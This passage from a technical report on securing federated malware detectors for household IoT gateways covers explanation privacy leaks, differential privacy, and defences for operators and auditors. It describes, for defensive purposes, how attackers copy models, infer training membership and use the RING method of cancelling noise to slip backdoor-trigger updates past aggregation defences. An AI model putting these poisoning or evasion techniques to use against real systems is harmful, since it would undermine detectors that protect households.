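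A sensor may have more trouble sending the data than doing the calculations. Many low-power radios carry at most 250 kilobits per second. At that speed, one round of EIFFeL would take about seven minutes of continuous transmission, RoFL's 51 megabytes would take about 27 minutes, and Armadillo would take about 21 seconds.

Dang and colleagues recommend that devices handle attestation and simple filtering, gateways screen for anomalies, and servers combine updates and keep the provenance records. A mains-powered gateway could also create range proofs for its sensors, but it would have to see their data. That is acceptable in a home where one household owns everything, but less so in a block of flats where many tenants share a gateway.

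## How can operators limit exposure and keep it useful for audits?

Cryptographic proofs can show an auditor that a calculation was correct, but they don't explain why a gateway raised an alarm. For that, the auditor needs explanations, logs and documents, and the operator has to decide who else may see them. Oksuz and colleagues identify five routes by which an attacker can obtain an explanation, and a measure that closes one often leaves the others open. The attacker may request the explanation from a service, derive it, get it from a leak in a report about someone else, obtain it through privileged access, or use a summary of the whole model that the operator has published.

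### Explanations released on request

A limit on queries is the simplest control. Suppose each account may request 20 explanations a day. An attacker who needs 1,000 would take 50 days with one account but one day with 50. Even with one account, the membership test that needs about 30 known records and then one query per target could start checking targets on the second day. Low-volume attacks can also look like ordinary use. Auditors may need thousands of explanations, so the operator has to exempt their accounts from the limit, which makes those accounts targets for theft.

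The operator can also report attributions in bands instead of exact values. The infected smart plug's attribution for addresses contacted was 5. If the service reports only a band from 4 to 6, a customer who knows the plug's reading and the average can only narrow the weight to between 0.4 and 0.6. But a customer who can keep querying the service can raise the number of addresses until the band changes, at 14 a minute. That is 12 above the average, so the customer can calculate the weight as 6 / 12 = 0.5. Bands therefore hide the weight better from someone with a stolen report than from someone who can query the live service. They also hide small changes from an auditor, such as a drift from 4.2 to 5.8.

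Noise has had mixed results. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that trains a copy of an image model on its predictions and explanations. Simple changes made the explanations look different but left in the information the attacker needed, so the copy's accuracy changed by only 0.49 percentage points on one dataset and 0.65 on another.

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) had much more success against membership inference in *DeepLeak*. They tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and found that extreme attributions, among other things, revealed which records were in the training data. They capped large values, masked parts of the explanations and added noise scaled to each method's sensitivity. These measures cut leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, and the explanations lost at most 3.3 per cent of their usefulness on average. The tests did not include network traffic.

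How much noise hinders an auditor depends on the question. Suppose the operator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each of the plug's two attributions, which are 1 for packet rate and 5 for addresses. An analyst looking at this one alarm would see the wrong feature ranked first about 24 per cent of the time. Noise would have little effect on an auditor who averages 1,000 similar alarms, because averaging reduces its standard deviation to about 0.13. An attacker who requests the same explanation 1,000 times can reduce the noise by the same amount. The operator can prevent this by saving the first noisy answer and returning it every time, although an attacker could still average the answers to slightly different inputs.

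### Explanations the attacker derives

An attacker who has a copy of the model can still generate explanations after the operator switches off the explanation service. A gateway's owner can compute attributions from the detector inside it, and an outsider can train a copy on the service's predictions and explain that copy. In one image study that Oksuz and colleagues review, explanations derived this way gave attackers part of the advantage that the real ones did.

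To slow copying of the model, the operator has to limit the predictions too, for example by returning "alarm" or "no alarm" without a score. Copying would still be possible. An outside auditor who sees only the verdict can't tell a borderline case from a certain one, so auditors would need a separate account that gives them the scores.

Protecting only the predictions doesn't work either. Attacks that also used explanations still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard, a defence that alters a model's confidence scores to confuse membership inference. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so guessing would score 0.5.

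### Reports about someone else

A stolen report can reveal the private readings behind an alarm, and limiting the thief's queries afterward does not prevent this. Operators can reduce the risk with ordinary controls, such as encrypting the report, restricting access to staff who need it, logging who opens it, and deleting it after a set time. Oksuz and colleagues list role-based access as a proposal that has not yet been evaluated against these attacks. Early deletion prevents an auditor from comparing this year's alarms with last year's, unless the operator keeps averages.

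Removing sensitive information from a report may not keep it private. In experiments by Duddu and Boutet, attackers could infer a person's race or sex from a model's explanations even when the model had never used that attribute, because other features were related to it. Similarly, a report that leaves out a household's device list might still reveal a medical device through related information.

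Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested noise against this kind of attack in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, using four sets of personal records and four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. Noise reduced the attack's success by up to 49.47 per cent, bringing it close to guessing. It helped in 119 of 128 attacks, or 93 per cent. (The paper also applies that percentage to all 352 attacks, but its other results rule this out.) Calibrated noise took at most 5.6 milliseconds per explanation on the researchers' equipment, and simple random noise took almost no time.

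Most measures of how faithfully the explanations reflect the model stayed about the same. This is surprising, because noise strong enough to hide a person's sex should also disturb the feature ranking. The measures may not be sensitive enough to detect the damage. A better test would be to give analysts noisy explanations of known faults and count how many faults they diagnose correctly.

### Privileged access and published summaries

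Staff and auditors with access to training data can compute values that customers cannot, such as self-influence, which measures how strongly a record affected the model's result on that same record. One attack in the review uses self-influence to recognise training data. Adding noise to the public service would not affect this attack.

The operator can instead let auditors run their tests on its own computers and take away only the results. The auditor must then trust that the operator has loaded the deployed model, but could check this by comparing the model's hash with attested hashes from a sample of gateways. Logging every test would discourage misuse.

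A published summary is harder to control because the operator can't withdraw it or limit how often people use it. Some operators explain a complex model by releasing a simpler one that imitates it. Naretto and colleagues found that the simpler model can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original does. Even a short detection rule, such as "alarm if a plug contacts more than eight addresses a minute", lets attackers keep their malware below the limit. An operator should therefore test a summary for leaks before publishing it, and publish a description in words if a working model leaks too much. Independent researchers then couldn't experiment with the model unless the operator gave them access under contract.

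### Differential privacy can hide poison

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one record. Let $p$ be the chance that training gives a certain kind of result, and $q$ the chance of the same kind of result after someone adds or removes one record. The training method is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, whatever the data and the kind of result,

$$p\le e^{\epsilon}q+\delta .$$

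With $\epsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding or removing one record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The usual training method limits each record's gradient to a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

Explanations computed only from a model trained with differential privacy reveal no more about the training records than the guarantee allows. But the guarantee doesn't cover the household whose alarm the operator explains, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. When Allana and colleagues trained models this way, it weakened their attack in only 44 per cent of cases and lowered accuracy by about 6 to 37 percentage points. They suggest the protection was limited because differential privacy hides whether a record was present, while their attack infers a missing attribute.

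Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that when devices add differential privacy noise themselves, the noise also hides the signs that a server uses to recognise poisoned updates. Researchers had hoped that the noise would weaken poisoning. The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* described differential privacy as a defence whatever the attacker's goal, provided that the attacker's influence is limited and the model can tolerate the noise.

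The researchers first tried two simple attacks. In one, malicious devices added the required noise and got past the server's defences, but the noise weakened the attack. In the other, they skipped the noise, which kept the attack strong but made the devices stand out. The researchers' own attack, RING, stays strong without standing out because it uses noise that cancels when the server adds the updates together.

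Suppose two malicious gateways each want to contribute −3. They agree on a random value of 7 and send −3 + 7 = 4 and −3 − 7 = −10. If honest updates are noisy enough to often range from −10 to 10, neither value looks odd, and together they still add up to the intended −6. The trick resembles the masks in secure aggregation, but here it hides the attack from the operator. It needs at least two malicious devices, and in this example the server must accept both for the random values to cancel.

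The RING attack is designed to make a model misclassify inputs that contain a chosen trigger. It succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average against six defences, including Krum and FLAME, on three image datasets and one text dataset. The attackers didn't need to know which defence the server used. Li and colleagues also tested possible countermeasures, but all of them reduced accuracy or privacy.

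An operator could avoid part of the problem by checking the updates first and adding noise to the total afterwards. Households would then have to trust either the operator or an attested checking program with their updates. Auditors can also test the finished model on known malware. This works however noisy the updates were, but it may miss a trigger the auditors don't know about.

Dang and colleagues warn that noise and clipping may also make a model worse at recognising rare classes. In a household fleet, the model could then make more errors for homes with unusual devices.

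### Training on altered traffic

If an attacker will get the model anyway, the operator can try to make it less useful for planning an evasion. Adversarial training searches for the change to each example that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the changed example:

$$\min_w\;\mathrm{E}\Bigl[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(w;x',y)\Bigr].$$

Here $w$ denotes the parameters, $\ell$ the loss, $y$ the correct label and $A(x)$ the changed versions of $x$ that an attacker could send. To detect the infected camera that avoided an alarm by padding its packets, the operator would add padded botnet traffic, still labelled as malicious, to the training data. The detector would then have to rely more on how often the camera makes connections.

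In the image tests by Xiong and colleagues, this helped much less when devices had different data. With ten search steps per example, training also takes roughly eleven times as much computation, which may be too much for a gateway.

Auditors can reuse this work by running the same altered traffic against every new version of the detector. They should also try changes that were not in the training, since a detector may learn to recognise only those it was trained on.

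### Different models on different gateways

Another option is to give gateways different models, so that a copy from one home is less useful against the rest. Suppose the operator divides the fleet equally among $k$ models, and an evasion prepared on one model works on each of the others with probability $t$. The expected share of the fleet exposed by one stolen model is then

$$\frac{1}{k}+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{k}\Bigr)t .$$

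With four models and a transfer rate of $t=0.3$, one stolen model exposes about 48 per cent of the fleet. With $t=0.99$, close to the rate for undefended models in the image tests, it exposes 99 per cent, so the variety gives almost no protection. The models in those tests came from one training system, and attacks might transfer less often between models with different architectures or features. An operator should measure $t$ with real traffic before paying for four models.

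Auditors would have to test four models. Each model would learn from only a quarter of the gateways, so an honest home with unusual devices would have fewer similar homes in its group and might look more suspicious.

### Randomised Modbus addresses

A moving-target defence keeps changing some part of a system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Sánchez Collado tested one on the Modbus detector from the Karlsruhe laboratory. The detector had relied heavily on the address in each message, so the defence gave devices a new random address for every connection. The table shows the detector's accuracy with fixed and random addresses, and then under attacks crafted to evade it.

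| Detector | Fixed addresses | Random addresses | Random addresses and crafted evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 99% | 95% | 13% |
| Isolation forest | 87% | 47% | Not reported |
| One-class support vector machine | 48% | 26% | Not reported |

The last two detectors are unsupervised, meaning they learn what normal traffic looks like without labelled attacks. The defence did more harm than good with these detectors because random addresses made the traffic look abnormal.

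Sánchez Collado writes in the dissertation's abstract that the defence can significantly improve robustness, and elsewhere that the random forest keeps about 95 per cent accuracy under adversarial changes. That figure matches the test with random addresses and no crafted evasion. With crafted evasion, accuracy was 13 per cent, and Sánchez Collado acknowledges in the same chapter that the defence alone does not stop such attacks. The dissertation doesn't report results for the same attack with fixed addresses, so it's unclear whether even 13 per cent is an improvement.

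The 95 per cent score may also be less impressive than it looks. About 97 per cent of the recorded Modbus traffic was harmless, so if the test used the same mix, a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored higher. The share of attacks caught would have been a better measure.

The address remained the random forest's most important feature, although its average attribution fell from 0.021 to 0.019. The attribution for payload length rose from 0.002 to 0.014. The detector therefore used more of the other information in each message, but this did not protect it from an attacker who could change that information too.

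A real installation would need a device that translates each random address back to the true one. This device would add some delay and could cut off communication if it failed. It would also have to keep a record of the translations so that auditors could tell which controller a log entry refers to. Anyone who stole that record could undo the randomisation in the logs.

### A plan for the gateway fleet

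An operator of household gateways could combine these measures as follows. The waiting times are suggestions, not results from experiments.

| Channel | Gateway's owner | Operator's staff | Outside auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Current models for the home's devices | All versions, for the training team only | Any version, on the operator's computers, within a day | Architecture only |
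| Training signals | Notice of a rejected update, after a week | Totals at once; single updates only during an investigation | Rejection records every month; single updates with two people's approval | Aggregation rule |
| Explanations | One sentence about each alarm, at once | Exact attributions for the alarm they are handling, at once | Exact attributions on test data; fleet averages every month | A general description |
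| Telemetry | Their own data, live | Live fault data; locations only for repairs | Signed logs without locations, after a week | Yearly totals |
| Documents | Instructions and the date updates end | Whatever their job requires | Alarm thresholds, training settings and known failures, in confidence | Test results; details of flaws after a fix |

The plan leaves the weights visible to owners because the gateway needs them to run. The gateway receives the model for another device type only after someone connects a device of that type. The aggregation rule is public, since hiding it gives little protection and makes it harder for an honest household to challenge a rejection.

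The week's delay before a rejection notice slows an attacker who is testing the limits of that rule. If the notices were the only feedback, an attacker who needs seven tries to find a cutoff would take seven weeks instead of seven rounds. But the attacker can also watch how the shared model changes, so the delay may be much shorter. An honest household waits at most a week before it can complain.

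Owners need an explanation as soon as an alarm is raised, because they have to decide whether to unplug, say, a camera. A sentence such as "this camera is contacting unusually many devices" is enough for that, and it contains no numbers that could help someone copy the model. Analysts need the numbers, but only for the case they are investigating, so the system can limit how many cases one account opens per hour. Auditors work mostly with test data, where exact attributions reveal nothing about any home.

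During training, a program in attested hardware could read the individual updates, apply the published rule and add privacy noise to the total. Staff would see the total, and the program would encrypt the rejected updates and save them for an investigation. During an attack, an auditor could get live access to the rejected updates and the telemetry for 48 hours if two people approved it and the access was permanently logged. Without this exception, the weekly and monthly delays would prevent auditors from helping while the attack was under way.

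Dang and colleagues recommend that operators also document who they allow to join training, which attacks they have tested, the known limits of their defences and how to restore an earlier model. An auditor can use these records to check whether a new version went through the promised tests before release.

The operator can test the plan before adopting it. One team gets each role's access in turn and tries to get malware past a set of test gateways, while auditors look for faults the operator has planted. Suppose that after exact attributions are replaced with bands, 53 of 100 malware samples get through instead of 60, and auditors find 17 of 20 planted faults instead of 18. The operator would then have to decide whether stopping seven more samples is worth missing one more fault.
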